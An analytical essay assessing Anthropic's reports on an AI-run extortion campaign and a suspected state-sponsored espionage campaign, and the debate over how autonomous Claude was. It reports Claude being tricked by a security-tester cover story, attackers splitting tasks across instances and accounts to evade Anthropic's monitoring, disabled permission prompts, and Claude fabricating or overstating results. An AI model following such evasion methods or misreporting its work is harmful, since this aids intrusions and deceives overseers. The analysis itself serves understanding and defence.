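The evidence is strongest for execution. Anthropic would be able to see from its logs which commands Claude issued, and it has consistently said that Claude was doing the hacking rather than just advising on it. The operator apparently did not approve every command. One of the simulated examples contains a note that the operator had "disabled confirmations", presumably Claude Code's requests for permission to act. That would remove the most frequent approval points, but the operator could still have given new instructions every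 few minutes.

It is harder to assess how far decisions were automated. Anthropic wrote that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions", including how to penetrate networks, which data to take and how to word the demands. Claude seems to have used real judgement in choosing the data, because the operator wanted anything sensitive and Claude had to work out what that meant for a church or a defence contractor. An operator attacking 17 organisations in a month might not have known enough about each to be more specific.

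The ransom amount looks more like a joint decision. Claude proposed a figure, but the operator had asked for the proposal and could change it. The simulated profit plan lists options, estimates the chance of success and ends with a recommendation, which only makes sense if someone else is going to choose. An operator who accepted every recommendation would have left the decision to Claude in practice, but Anthropic has not said how often the operator accepted them.

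The operator decided to commit extortion, chose the kind of victim and told Claude when to start turning the data into money. One might naturally call these decisions strategic and Claude's tactical.

Anthropic used the words that way in November, when it wrote that the people behind the espionage campaign had "strategic supervisory roles" while the AI did the tactical work. If both reports are taken literally, Claude made strategic decisions in the extortion campaign but not in the espionage campaign, which Anthropic considers more autonomous. More likely, Anthropic used "strategic" more loosely in August.

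### Covering every stage and acting without direction

Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, Anthropic wrote that in the extortion campaign "humans remained very much in the loop directing operations", and it repeated the point in its shorter announcement.

These statements are compatible if "end-to-end" refers to the stages of the attack. Claude worked on all of them, from the first scan to the ransom note, but a person could still have stepped in often to tell it what to do next.

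Klein's other remarks support this reading. In the same interview, he said one person could now do a team's work "with the assistance of agentic systems", which implies that there is a person to assist. In the video, the investigators said AI could "help" with every step of an attack like this, "end to end".

In later research at Anthropic, Guru and colleagues gave each of 832 banned accounts a risk score based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact. The number of attack techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). Dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many techniques as the espionage campaign, which got the maximum score. The researchers attributed this to the way the campaign's AI linked the stages together by itself. The score is Anthropic's own and does not measure autonomy directly, but the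 results suggest that the number of things an AI did is a poor guide to how independently it did them.

The two descriptions of the operator's involvement are still in some tension. "Gently nudge" suggests someone who looked in occasionally, while "very much in the loop directing operations" suggests someone who was running the attack. Anthropic did not explain the change or publish new evidence about the extortion campaign with it.

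Anthropic's descriptions may differ in large part because it was comparing the case with different things. In August, the obvious comparison was with criminals who asked a chatbot for advice, and this operator did far less of the work than they did. By November, Anthropic was comparing the case with an operation in which it thought people had done far less. It also had a reason to emphasise the contrast each time, since it was presenting each campaign as unprecedented. Both descriptions could still be true, but they are poor guides to how much people actually did.

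In the most plausible account, the operator wrote the initial guide, steered Claude during the intrusions and asked for the extortion schemes, while Claude carried out most of the technical work and made many of the smaller choices. This division of work resembles Anthropic's September 2026 description of "vibe hacking", in which operators set a general goal and let the AI examine the network, write and run scripts, and repeat until the goal is met. Anthropic noted that these operators often don't understand the networks they are attacking. Such an operator can direct an attack without being able to supervise it very closely.

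### What Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic gave no percentage for the AI's share of the work and did not say how many times the operator intervened. Even rough figures would help, such as how many messages the operator sent per victim or how long Claude typically worked between them, because "in the loop" could describe an operator who sent five messages per victim or five hundred.

NBC News reported that it was not known how many victims had paid or how much the operator had made. The demands show only what the operator hoped to get. Without payment figures, there is no way to tell whether Claude was good at setting ransoms, and the amounts it calculated from victims' accounts may have been no more effective than amounts a criminal made up.

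The most vivid material in the report is simulated: the instruction file, the summaries of Claude's work, the profit plan and the ransom notes. According to Anthropic's announcement, its threat-intelligence team created the profit plan and a ransom note for research and demonstration, and based the note on an analysis of files from the real operation. These examples illustrate Anthropic's account but can't corroborate it, and details such as the disabled confirmations or the supplied access details may not match what happened. There are, however, good reasons not to publish a working attack guide or a real victim's details.

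Anthropic also did not say which Claude model the operator used. This matters mainly to anyone who wants to compare the campaign with the model's pre-deployment tests.

Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic, with little outside confirmation. The company declined to name the victims, and none appears to have come forward. It said it had shared technical indicators, including IP and email addresses according to the video, with authorities and partners, but it did not publish them in the report. Press coverage added little beyond Klein's comments. Gizmodo, for instance, gave the same three-month duration and range of ransoms as NBC News. The operator does not appear to have been arrested or publicly identified.

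## Anthropic's case that AI ran most of the espionage campaign

The extortionist directed Claude personally, but the spies built software to do most of the directing for them. Anthropic argues that people therefore did little except choose the targets and authorise a few risky steps. Claude found the weaknesses, broke in, moved through the networks and sorted what it stole. Anthropic believes the espionage campaign was the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention.

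Anthropic claims that Claude did the work between one human decision and the next, but it has never said that Claude acted without human direction. Klein told CyberScoop that the campaign was the most autonomous misuse his team had seen, by which he was comparing it with earlier cases, not claiming full autonomy.

### How the attack framework worked

An operator entered a target, and the attack framework assigned it to Claude. Klein said in The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic's AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) that the attacks began "literally with the click of a button".

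The framework divided each operation into small technical jobs, such as scanning for flaws, checking whether a password worked or extracting data. It gave these jobs to separate instances of Claude, copies of the model running at the same time, each with its own instructions. This let the spies attack several organisations at once and hid what they were doing, because each job looked like routine security work and no instance had the full context. The spies also posed as employees of cybersecurity firms doing defensive tests, much as the extortionist had.

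They hid their activity from Anthropic in a similar way. Logan Graham, head of the company's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, described the method to Congress in December 2025. The group spread the jobs over many accounts and routed its traffic through a private network that disguised its origin, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's hearing transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anyone looking at a single account would have seen only a fragment of the attack.

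The framework also collected what the instances found and used it to write their next requests, so a list of machines from one job could become the starting point for another. Claude kept its own files listing the services it had discovered, the credentials it had collected and the data it had taken. Some of the work lasted several days, and the operators could pause and resume it without reconstructing what had happened.

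Anthropic is not entirely clear about how much of this coordination Claude did. It says the framework used Claude to break attacks into tasks for subordinate instances. But it also says the framework's "orchestration logic" kept track of the attack and moved it from phase to phase, while Claude carried out specific technical actions. Both are probably true, with some instances of Claude planning and delegating inside a structure that people had programmed. Anthropic published a simplified diagram of the system but not its code, so outsiders can't tell how many of the decisions people had written into the code.

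To build the framework, the spies had to write scripts, set up servers and connect Claude to its tools, which included a web browser, code-analysis software and remote machines it could run commands on. Anthropic says their custom development went into connecting existing tools rather than creating new ones. They could presumably reuse most of this work for each new target, so the human effort per target would have fallen as the campaign grew. The effort of building the framework therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's account of how the attacks ran.

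### The six phases

Anthropic divides the campaign into six phases. In the first, people chose the targets and persuaded Claude to take part, and Anthropic describes Claude's involvement as minimal.

In the second phase, Claude catalogued the targets' systems, studied how users logged in and looked for possible weaknesses, keeping separate records for each organisation. In one of the successful intrusions, it mapped the internal network and identified the databases and other valuable systems. This suggests that the phases overlapped, since mapping an internal network normally requires some access to it.

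In the third phase, Claude looked for a way in. In Anthropic's example, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, researched how to exploit it, and wrote and tested the necessary code. It then wrote a report for a human operator, who reviewed the findings and approved the attack. Claude used the flaw to get in and began exploring the internal systems. According to Anthropic, this sequence took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes.

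In the fourth phase, Claude tried to gain more access. It collected passwords and other credentials from the victim's systems, tried them on different machines and worked out what each one gave access to. It used the results to decide where to go next. People reviewed the credentials and authorised access to particularly sensitive systems.

Anthropic says Claude had the most autonomy in the fifth phase, when it collected data. The operators told it to search one technology company's databases and identify proprietary information. Anthropic also describes an example in which Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, extracted account details, created a hidden account for future access, downloaded the results and sorted them by sensitivity and usefulness. This took Claude two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing its summary and approving the final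 selection of data.

The sixth phase was documentation, although Claude had been writing records throughout. Anthropic describes this phase as fully autonomous. The records made it easier for one operator to take over from another. Some evidence suggests that the group also passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. Anthropic does not say what those teams did or whether they used AI, so its account may leave out human work that came after the intrusions.

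The times are for two illustrative sequences. Anthropic does not say whether they were typical, or how long people spent on attacks that failed.

### The approval points

Anthropic identifies three approval points: before Claude went from surveying a target to exploiting it, before it used stolen credentials to move through a network, and before the group decided which data to take and keep. Graham listed the same three in his written testimony. Anthropic's announcement gave a figure of four to six decision points but did not list them. Choosing the target would be a fourth, and some approvals may have happened more than once.

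Claude did a lot of work before each approval. In the break-in example, it found and chose a method, wrote the attack code and confirmed that it worked before the operator reviewed its report and authorised the method's use.

The rule for stolen credentials seems to have been looser than the short list suggests. Anthropic first says that people authorised their use for moving through a network. But its description of the fourth phase says that Claude tested the credentials across systems by itself, and that people only reviewed them and approved access to especially sensitive systems. Perhaps one approval covered the whole phase, with extra permission for the most sensitive systems.

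The operator may have approved taking the data only after it was stolen. In the database example, Claude downloaded the results to a "local system" before anyone approved the final selection. Anthropic does not say where that system was, but if it belonged to the attackers, the data had already left the victim and the operator was only deciding what to keep.

Klein told The Wall Street Journal that at these points people said things to Claude like "Yes, continue", "Don't continue" and "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" The first two support Anthropic's argument well. An official who gives a team of human hackers permission to proceed has not done the hacking, and there is no obvious reason to describe the work differently when the team is software. But in the third example, the person who notices that a result looks wrong contributes expertise as well as permission.

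CyberScoop put more weight on this human checking, counting at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram at which a person checked Claude's output or sent it back to do more work. Klein confirmed that after Claude listed the systems it had found, it did not try to break into them until a person had reviewed the list.

Politicians also described the campaign's autonomy in different ways. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "partially autonomous" in its headline. At the hearing three weeks later, Representative Josh Brecheen, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, said such attacks could now happen with "little to no human interaction". In his written testimony to the committee, Graham called the campaign highly autonomous but said it "still fundamentally required a human operator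 at various decision points to progress".

### The evidence for autonomy

Anthropic bases its 80 to 90 percent estimate on the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At its busiest, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first announced a much higher rate, then corrected it the next day.) Nobody could have typed or approved those requests one by one. Anthropic says this "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance".

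The speed rules out misuse in which a hacker asks a chatbot for advice and then types in the commands, but it is weaker evidence about who was making the decisions. Many instances of Claude were running in parallel, so the combined rate does not show how long any one of them worked without human guidance. The framework could also have produced rapid requests by following a sequence that people had programmed.

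Anthropic also points out that Claude took in far more data than it wrote as text, which suggests that it was analysing stolen information rather than writing explanations for people to read. A hacker who wanted advice would probably have asked short questions and received long answers. The imbalance is weak evidence by itself, because summarising a long document with a chatbot produces a similar one. But together with the request rate, it fits an agent that reads the result of each action before taking the next. Anthropic did not publish the amounts of data or text.

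The patterns of activity are more ambiguous. Klein told VentureBeat that they were so unlike human behaviour that "it was like watching a machine pretending to be human". But the operators kept office hours, and Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that they also took lunch breaks and observed Chinese national holidays. VentureBeat's article needs some caution because it attributes phrases to Anthropic's report that are not there, including "10-15 skilled operators" and "months of preparation".

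Both descriptions could be accurate if Claude worked at machine speed while people were in the office. But an agent that could work alone for hours would not need to stop when its operators went to lunch. The breaks may only reflect when operators started jobs and answered Claude's requests for approval. Still, the breaks suggest that people were usually nearby while Claude worked. Anthropic's published evidence does not show how closely they were watching.

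Graham gave Congress much the same estimate as Klein, that Claude did the work of a ten-person team managed by one operator, but did not explain how the company arrived at it. The estimate is better evidence of productivity than of autonomy, because a person could supervise a tool closely and still do ten people's work with it. But it makes Anthropic's account of the approval points more plausible, since one person managing the equivalent of ten hackers against several targets at once can't give detailed instructions to all of them.

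### Targets and results

The group breached as many as four of the roughly 30 organisations it targeted, according to The Wall Street Journal. Some news coverage confused the targets with the victims. CyberScoop, for example, wrote in its opening paragraph that the hackers used Claude to "breach at least 30 different organizations".

Anthropic has not named the victims but says they included major technology companies and government agencies. Guru and colleagues later added that the group had compromised critical infrastructure and government targets in more than one country. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal that the US government was not among the victims but would not say whether any part of the government had been a target. In some cases, the intruders stole sensitive information.

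Graham acknowledged in his testimony that most of the attempts failed, but he did not say why. The targets may have had good defences, Claude may have made mistakes, or Anthropic may have shut down the accounts before the attackers could finish. The last explanation is plausible because, according to Graham, Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. One of its automated systems flagged the activity, and people then investigated.

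The failures limit what the campaign shows about Claude's ability, but they are consistent with the claim that it worked largely by itself, since an agent can fail autonomously. Anthropic's most detailed examples of autonomy are of attacks that worked, which were a small minority. But a low success rate matters less to an attacker who can try 30 organisations without assigning a team to each.

Besides the working hours, Anthropic's evidence of Chinese state sponsorship included the group's disguised infrastructure and its choice of targets, which Klein said matched the likely aims of China's Ministry of State Security. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to "smear and slander" China. The attribution affects what the campaign shows about other attackers, who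 may lack a government's money or staff, but it has little bearing on how autonomous Claude was.

### False findings and familiar tools

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It passed off useless credentials and public information as finds and reported successes that had not happened, Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security. The operators therefore had to check its results, which took time and made the campaign less effective. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

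Such errors are especially troublesome in a system that carries results from one task to the next. If Claude wrongly reports that it has access to a machine, the framework may assign more work that depends on that access. Some errors will be caught without human help, such as a false password that fails as soon as an agent tries it. Others are harder to catch automatically. If Claude labels a document secret when it has been on a public website for years, someone has to know enough about the target to recognise the mistake.

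Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude "would exaggerate its access and capabilities, and that's what required the human review". If so, at least some of the human involvement at the approval points was there because the AI could not yet do without it, rather than because a state would want a person to authorise a break-in.

Anthropic says the attackers had to validate all of Claude's claimed results carefully, which is hard to reconcile with the short review times in its examples. Two to ten minutes is not long for checking up to four hours of technical work. The times may cover only the approval itself, or the operators may have checked less carefully in practice, but Anthropic does not say which.

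The group used ordinary open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and Graham testified that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

Anthropic treats the spies' use of ordinary tools as part of its case, because secret software or newly discovered techniques could otherwise have explained much of their success. It argues that the advance was having an AI coordinate tools that anyone could download, and that less experienced groups might eventually do the same. That is a reasonable argument about what was new, but ordinary tools can also do a lot of the work themselves. A network scanner checks thousands of machines automatically whether a person or an AI starts it. Claude's distinctive contribution would have been choosing what to run, interpreting the output and deciding what to try next.

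### The escalation from the extortion campaign

The two campaigns had much in common, including the use of Kali Linux and the pretence of legitimate security work. But Anthropic called the espionage campaign a significant escalation because people intervened much less often, even though the attack was larger.

The two campaigns differ most clearly in how people directed Claude. The extortionist steered it during the intrusions, whereas in the espionage campaign the framework supplied most of Claude's next instructions and people made decisions mainly at set points. Claude also worked out for itself how to break into the spies' targets, but Anthropic's accounts are less clear about whether it did the same for the extortionist.

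The claim about size is less certain. The spies had more targets than the extortionist but not necessarily more victims, since they got into only a handful of those targets. Anthropic's description of how the two operations worked supports the idea of an escalation, but there are no figures for its size.

The spies also had the resources to build a complex system first, so human involvement fell partly because people had done some of the work beforehand. That was still an important change, because a framework can run many intrusions, while instructions typed during an intrusion only help with that one.

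Klein told CyberScoop that attackers' use of AI had progressed rapidly. In March 2025, attackers were copying text from chatbot conversations to try to build malware and phishing messages. After Claude Code came out, they used it to write scripts faster. By September, the spies were using Claude to carry out the operation itself. Anthropic attributes the change to models that could follow complex instructions, work in loops with only occasional human input and use a wide range of software tools. It says these abilities either did not exist a year earlier or were much less developed.

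In September 2026, Anthropic reported that publicly available programs such as PentAGI reproduced much of the framework's structure, so later attackers did not necessarily have to build their own. It also described a data theft by suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters in which AI agents did nearly all the work. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reported that the attackers stole more than 2,100 cloud access tokens, covering more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

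## The sceptics' case that the autonomy was overstated

The critics doubted that Claude had done as much of the hacking by itself as Anthropic claimed, and they complained that Anthropic had left them no way to check. Few denied that somebody had used Claude for hacking. Most were reacting, in the days after 13 November 2025, to the espionage campaign. Attacks in 2026 have weakened some of their objections, particularly the argument that AI models could not do this kind of work, but the objection about evidence is about as strong as it was.

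### Missing evidence

Other security specialists shared Kevin Beaumont's complaint about the missing indicators of compromise. A consultant who posts as Kostas T rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack, a technology news site. A hacking specialist known as djnn listed what such reports usually contain, including the domain names and addresses the attackers used, the signatures of their files, and advice on how to spot them. Anthropic supplied almost none of this, and did not name any of the spies' hacking tools.

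The security blog mbgsec pointed out that Anthropic had described the operation well enough for a capable hacker to copy it, but not enough for a defender to find it.

Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, gave the best reply, in SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure*. He wanted the same evidence as the other critics, plus statements from victims and governments, but argued that its absence did not invalidate Anthropic's claims. Victims may need to finish their investigations before they speak, and governments are careful about accusing other states. Bell expected more clarity within days or weeks.

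That position was reasonable the day after the disclosure but is harder to defend a year later, because no victim appears to have identified itself and no government appears to have published its own account of the campaign. Klein said Anthropic shared indicators privately, but that helps only the people who received them.

Even a full set of indicators would not settle the argument about autonomy. An address or a file signature can show that spies were in a network and may help to identify them, but it can't show whether a person or Claude chose the next command. Outsiders would need the logs, or at least a count of the operators' messages, to judge that. Anthropic could have published the count without helping any attacker or exposing any victim, so its omission is harder to excuse than that of the indicators.

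Anthropic partly changed its practice in its September 2026 report, where it published indicators for several hacking cases, such as addresses that attackers had connected from and domains they controlled. One section gave indicators for a group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, so state involvement does not seem to rule out publishing them. The National (2026) still quoted a user of X who called the new report more material "that cannot be verified". That complaint was less fair this time, at least for the cases where Anthropic had published indicators that defenders could look for.

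### Why the attackers would get better results than other users

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that the spies could get AI models to do what nobody else could. In remarks quoted in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, he asked why the models would give attackers 90 percent of what they wanted when other users have to deal with flattery, obstruction and hallucinations.

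But the spies had much the same trouble as everyone else, since they had to trick Claude into helping and then got unreliable results. Tentler also seems to have read the 80 to 90 percent as a success rate, whereas Anthropic meant the share of the work that Claude did, regardless of its quality.

The spies also did not need a secret way of using the model. mbgsec thought that anyone who could get Claude Code to write and improve a useful program could have built something similar, because both tasks require giving the model the right information, connecting its tools and dividing the job into manageable pieces. Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes than a company that uses AI to analyse its own data, which usually wants a complete answer. A spy searching stolen files can miss some of the important ones and still get useful information.

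Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that it was difficult to link the stages of a complex attack without a person to check the results, especially if the model made up credentials. She thought the campaign looked like a "hybrid model", with AI running the operation under human direction, and was closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy. Seun Ajao, a senior lecturer in data science at Manchester Metropolitan University, found many of the details believable, including the hallucinations and the small number of breaches, but thought Anthropic had probably overstated the AI's role.

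Mitrokotsa's description is fairly close to Anthropic's, which also has people approving the critical steps. The main factual disagreement is about how much checking and correcting went on around those steps, and Anthropic's evidence does not settle this.

Mitrokotsa's general point about linking stages has weakened as models have improved. By December 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). That makes such an operation more plausible, but it can't show that the models of September 2025 could run one.

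Some sceptics also asked why Chinese spies would use an American model at all. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked this sarcastically, given how well China was supposed to be doing in AI. mbgsec argued more seriously that a group that wanted to keep its system secret had plenty of Chinese models to choose from.

Anthropic's later cases suggest that attackers want good models enough to accept some risk of exposure. In September 2026, the company described another group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, who had used Claude for espionage. It also described a busy criminal trade in stolen access to AI models. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed each time. This evidence comes from the company that sells Claude, and it makes the model look good.

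### Old tools and ordinary scripts

Beaumont was right that the spies used familiar techniques, and Anthropic agrees. Other sceptics questioned how much Claude added to them. Mitrokotsa thought existing attack software and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. mbgsec suspected that open-source tools did most of the work when Claude surveyed a target, and thought collecting passwords was a job for ordinary software. Packages that let AI agents operate hacking tools were already available. heise online mentions one called Hexstrike, which connects agents to more than 150 security tools but still needs a lot of human intervention and expertise.

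The security researcher Daniel Card doubted that attackers needed AI orchestration. He complained that many organisations can't patch the servers they know about or stop their staff from choosing bad passwords, and that attackers already wreck these organisations with simple scripts.

Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, answered this objection in Live Science. He said that the attacks themselves were trivial, but that people who dismissed them for that reason were missing the point. He was worried because the AI had largely run the sequence itself. He compared the campaign to a "hello world" program, a beginner's first exercise in a programming language, which does nothing useful but shows that the system works.

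A script can only handle situations its author anticipated, but in Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude wrote code for the particular flaw it had found. The blogger mbgsec dismissed much else in the report but called this example "very cool / scary", and also saw a huge advantage for attackers in having Claude work out which stolen password opened which system.

The novelty objection is therefore strong only against the claim that the techniques were new, which Anthropic didn't make. But Wilkes relied on Anthropic's account of the orchestration. If the framework's programmers had set most of the order of tasks in advance, Mitrokotsa's phrase "advanced automation" would be the better description.

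### Four breaches in thirty attempts

Bell worked out that a "handful" of successes among 30 targets meant a success rate of roughly 10 to 17 percent. He wrote that for a sophisticated state-sponsored operation, this could mean that the defences had worked or that the AI-driven approach had significant limitations.

This argument lacks a comparable figure for human teams attacking the same sort of organisation, so four breaches in thirty might be poor or quite good. Human hackers also fail often, but spies don't publish their failures and targets may never notice them.

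The rate also depends heavily on who the targets are. In spring 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) used Claude against European political parties, media companies, think-tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic counted 42 targets, and the hacktivist got inside at least 14 of them, or one in three. That is more than twice the success rate of a state-sponsored group, probably because a small party or think-tank is easier to break into than a large technology company, although the hacktivist may also have had a better model.

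In any case, a low success rate is weak evidence against autonomy, since an agent can fail without human help.

### Marketing and regulatory capture

"This Anthropic thing is a marketing stunt," Card wrote on X. The report itself lends this some support. Anthropic ended it by arguing that the abilities the spies exploited also made Claude crucial for defence. It urged security teams to experiment with AI and said its own investigators had used Claude extensively on the case. It has since cited the campaign in its public account of AI's risks, alongside the thousands of software vulnerabilities that one of its newer models found.

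After US senator Chris Murphy reacted to the report, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a more serious accusation. He told Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want to bend regulation to their advantage. The Stack quotes LeCun as saying that Anthropic was scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anyone can download and run such models, so they compete with the models Anthropic sells access to.

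A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Anthropic also published details that a marketing department would probably have left out, including that Claude invented results, that most of the attacks failed, and that a simple cover story was enough to get the model to take part.

LeCun's theory also fits the facts awkwardly. The spies used a closed model on Anthropic's own servers, and Anthropic felt obliged to explain why it should keep releasing such models. Neither its report nor its announcement called for restrictions on open models. The case could be used to argue indirectly for closed developers, since Anthropic could detect and ban the spies only because they were using its service, but neither document made that argument. LeCun had an interest of his own, because Meta had released many of its models for anyone to download.

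### The corrections to Anthropic's account

Anthropic first announced that the AI had made "thousands of requests per second" at the peak of the attack. The next day, the company changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second" and acknowledged the error in a note at the foot of the page. If "multiple" means a few, the original rate was about a thousand times too high.

The full report had given the lower rate from the start, so the mistake was in the summary for general readers and probably not in the company's analysis of its logs. It still misled at least one careful reader. Bell, writing within a day of the disclosure, accepted the original rate and asked how the group had paid for so many requests and avoided detection. Both questions are much less pressing at the corrected rate.

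The corrected rate of several requests per second is also less impressive. An AI agent can make a request every few seconds, so a modest number working in parallel could reach that rate. It is still too fast for a person typing, but it is ordinary for a group running many agents at once.

Anthropic also expressed different degrees of certainty about who was responsible. In the announcement, it assessed "with high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. In the full report, as first published, it went further and stated this as fact, and Bell noted that the report did not explain how Anthropic had reached that attribution. By September 2026, Anthropic was referring to "a suspected state-sponsored campaign", though this change may mean little, since the company applies "suspected" to other groups in the same document.

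The two 2025 documents still differ in other ways. The report says the spies claimed to work for security firms, while the announcement says they told Claude that it worked for one. More importantly, the announcement says AI performed 80 to 90 percent of "the campaign", while the report applies that figure only to tactical work.

Anthropic had faced similar criticism in 2024, after Jason Clinton, then its chief information security officer, wrote that its Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". The security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model seemed to have hallucinated both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix for it. Clinton replied that he had written the post for "a broad, non-expert audience", according to The Stack.

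Both times, Anthropic was writing for the general public when it exaggerated what its model had done. This is a good reason to rely on the full report where it differs from the announcement, and to be wary of any striking figure that Anthropic does not explain. But it is weak evidence that the company made up the campaign or misread its logs. Anthropic publicly corrected the rate within a day, although the correction weakened its story.

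### What other investigators saw in 2025

OpenAI and the security company Volexity each reported on suspected China-linked hackers in October 2025, the month before Anthropic's disclosure. The Stack cited both reports as better disclosures than Anthropic's, because Volexity published indicators of compromise and OpenAI matched the hackers' behaviour to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue.

Volexity's evidence is especially useful because it did not come from an AI developer's logs. The company concluded "with a high degree of confidence" that a group it calls UTA0388 was using large language models to help with its operations. It based this on the group's speed, the variety of its campaigns and nonsensical decisions that a person would have been unlikely to make. Volexity warned that no single piece of evidence could prove the use of AI.

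So outsiders can sometimes recognise AI-assisted hacking, partly by the sort of mistakes that Anthropic's critics found suspicious. But Volexity could establish only that a group had used AI, not how much of the work the AI had done.

The activity OpenAI described was more basic. Its examples included hackers who used its models to write simple prototypes, of low to middling quality, of software for controlling hacked machines. This kind of programming help is far less than an agent running an intrusion.

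Both reports support the view that hackers linked to China were using AI in 2025. Neither confirms anything about the espionage campaign that Anthropic described, and both describe attackers who depended on AI less than the spies in that campaign did. That doesn't count against Anthropic, because it never claimed that the campaign was typical.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated operations rather than just answering questions. The attackers used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models.

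The amount of human direction varied widely. Some attackers used Claude as a programming assistant. Others had it run commands inside victims' networks while a person chose each target. In the most autonomous cases, groups of agents broke in and stole data from several victims at once, for hours or days, with minimal supervision. One criminal found a method that worked against an AI company and then tried it, with small adjustments, on about thirty others in roughly four days.

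Anthropic added two qualifications that support the sceptics' case. People kept the decisions that mattered most to them, including how to make money from the data, and several of the most serious breaches came from operations in which a person directed every step. More autonomy made attacks faster and cheaper, but not necessarily more harmful.

Anthropic was also more cautious with figures in this report. It did not estimate the AI's share of the work as a percentage in any of the hacking cases, and it did not revisit the earlier figure of 80 to 90 percent. Its closest estimate was "nearly all", for the theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates.

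Anthropic wrote that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, but some of its cases involved more than running the familiar tools of 2025 with a script. The French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in website software, and it worked on at least four sites. The Chinese-speaking group had agents searching for flaws around the clock, and one of its automated processes produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. These may all be new examples of well-known kinds of flaw, in which case Anthropic's statement is accurate.

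Most of this evidence has the same weakness as the 2025 reports, because Anthropic is describing what it saw in its own logs. Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian group's methods in July 2026, which helps to confirm that the attacks took place, but it doesn't show how autonomously the AI worked.

### Governments and a named victim

In a different case, the European Commission confirmed in November 2026 that it had detected an "AI-generated cybercampaign" against it on 22 October (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*). The Commission took several applications offline as a precaution and had restored most of them by the time of the announcement. It did not say who was responsible.

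The attack reportedly disrupted the Commission's personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, cited a Politico report that the EU's cybersecurity service had traced the attack to Artex. Artex is a free attack framework, released in July 2026, that uses commercial AI models to find and exploit flaws. The Commission's spokesman would not name the tool and said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly.

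This case has a named victim, a public body that investigated, and a tool that anyone can examine, which is much of what the critics wanted from Anthropic a year earlier. However, "AI-generated" is vague, and the Commission has not said how often people intervened.

The FBI had warned the week before that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the Artex software, and that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. That is similar to the one to four hours in Anthropic's example of a break-in. Attacks that fast were possible by late 2026, which removes one reason to doubt the example, though these later attackers had newer software and probably better models.

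On 24 November, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using frameworks such as Artex and PentAGI, which security testers had built for their own work. Compared with people working without them, the frameworks were faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale.

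The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It described the attacks as noisy and so fairly easy to detect, as mbgsec had said of the espionage campaign.

This agrees with Beaumont and Card about the methods and with Wilkes about their importance. The attackers could already do each of these things, but can now do them faster, to more organisations and for less money. The NCSC had expected this, judging it almost certain in an earlier forecast that by 2027 AI would help attackers exploit known flaws and increase the number of attacks on unpatched systems. Its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), predicted gains in speed, scale and efficiency but little change in attackers' goals.

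The agency's account also bears on LeCun's accusation. It listed "cheap, capable open models" among the reasons for the rise, along with illegal resellers of access to commercial models. The NCSC does not sell models, so Anthropic did not simply invent the worry about misuse of open models to hurt its competitors. That worry does not justify regulating open models out of existence, and the resellers show that attackers misuse closed models too.

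The size of the rise is less clear. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that officials acknowledged at the beginning of November that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. The two statements may be about different things, since the number of attacks that use AI could rise quickly while the total rises more slowly if some attackers are replacing older methods.

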